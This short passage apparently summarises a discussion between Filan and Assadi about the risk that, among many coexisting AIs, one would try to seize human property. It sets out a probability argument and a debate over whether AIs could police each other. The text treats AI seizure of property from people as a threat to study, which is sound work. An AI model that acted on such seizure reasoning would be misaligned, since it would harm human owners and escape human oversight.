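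Filan raised a similar worry about many AIs coexisting. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, independently of the others, at least one in a group of 140 would more likely than not try. A successful seizure would give the rest less reason to hold back. Assadi suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the whole system, as the US government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson.
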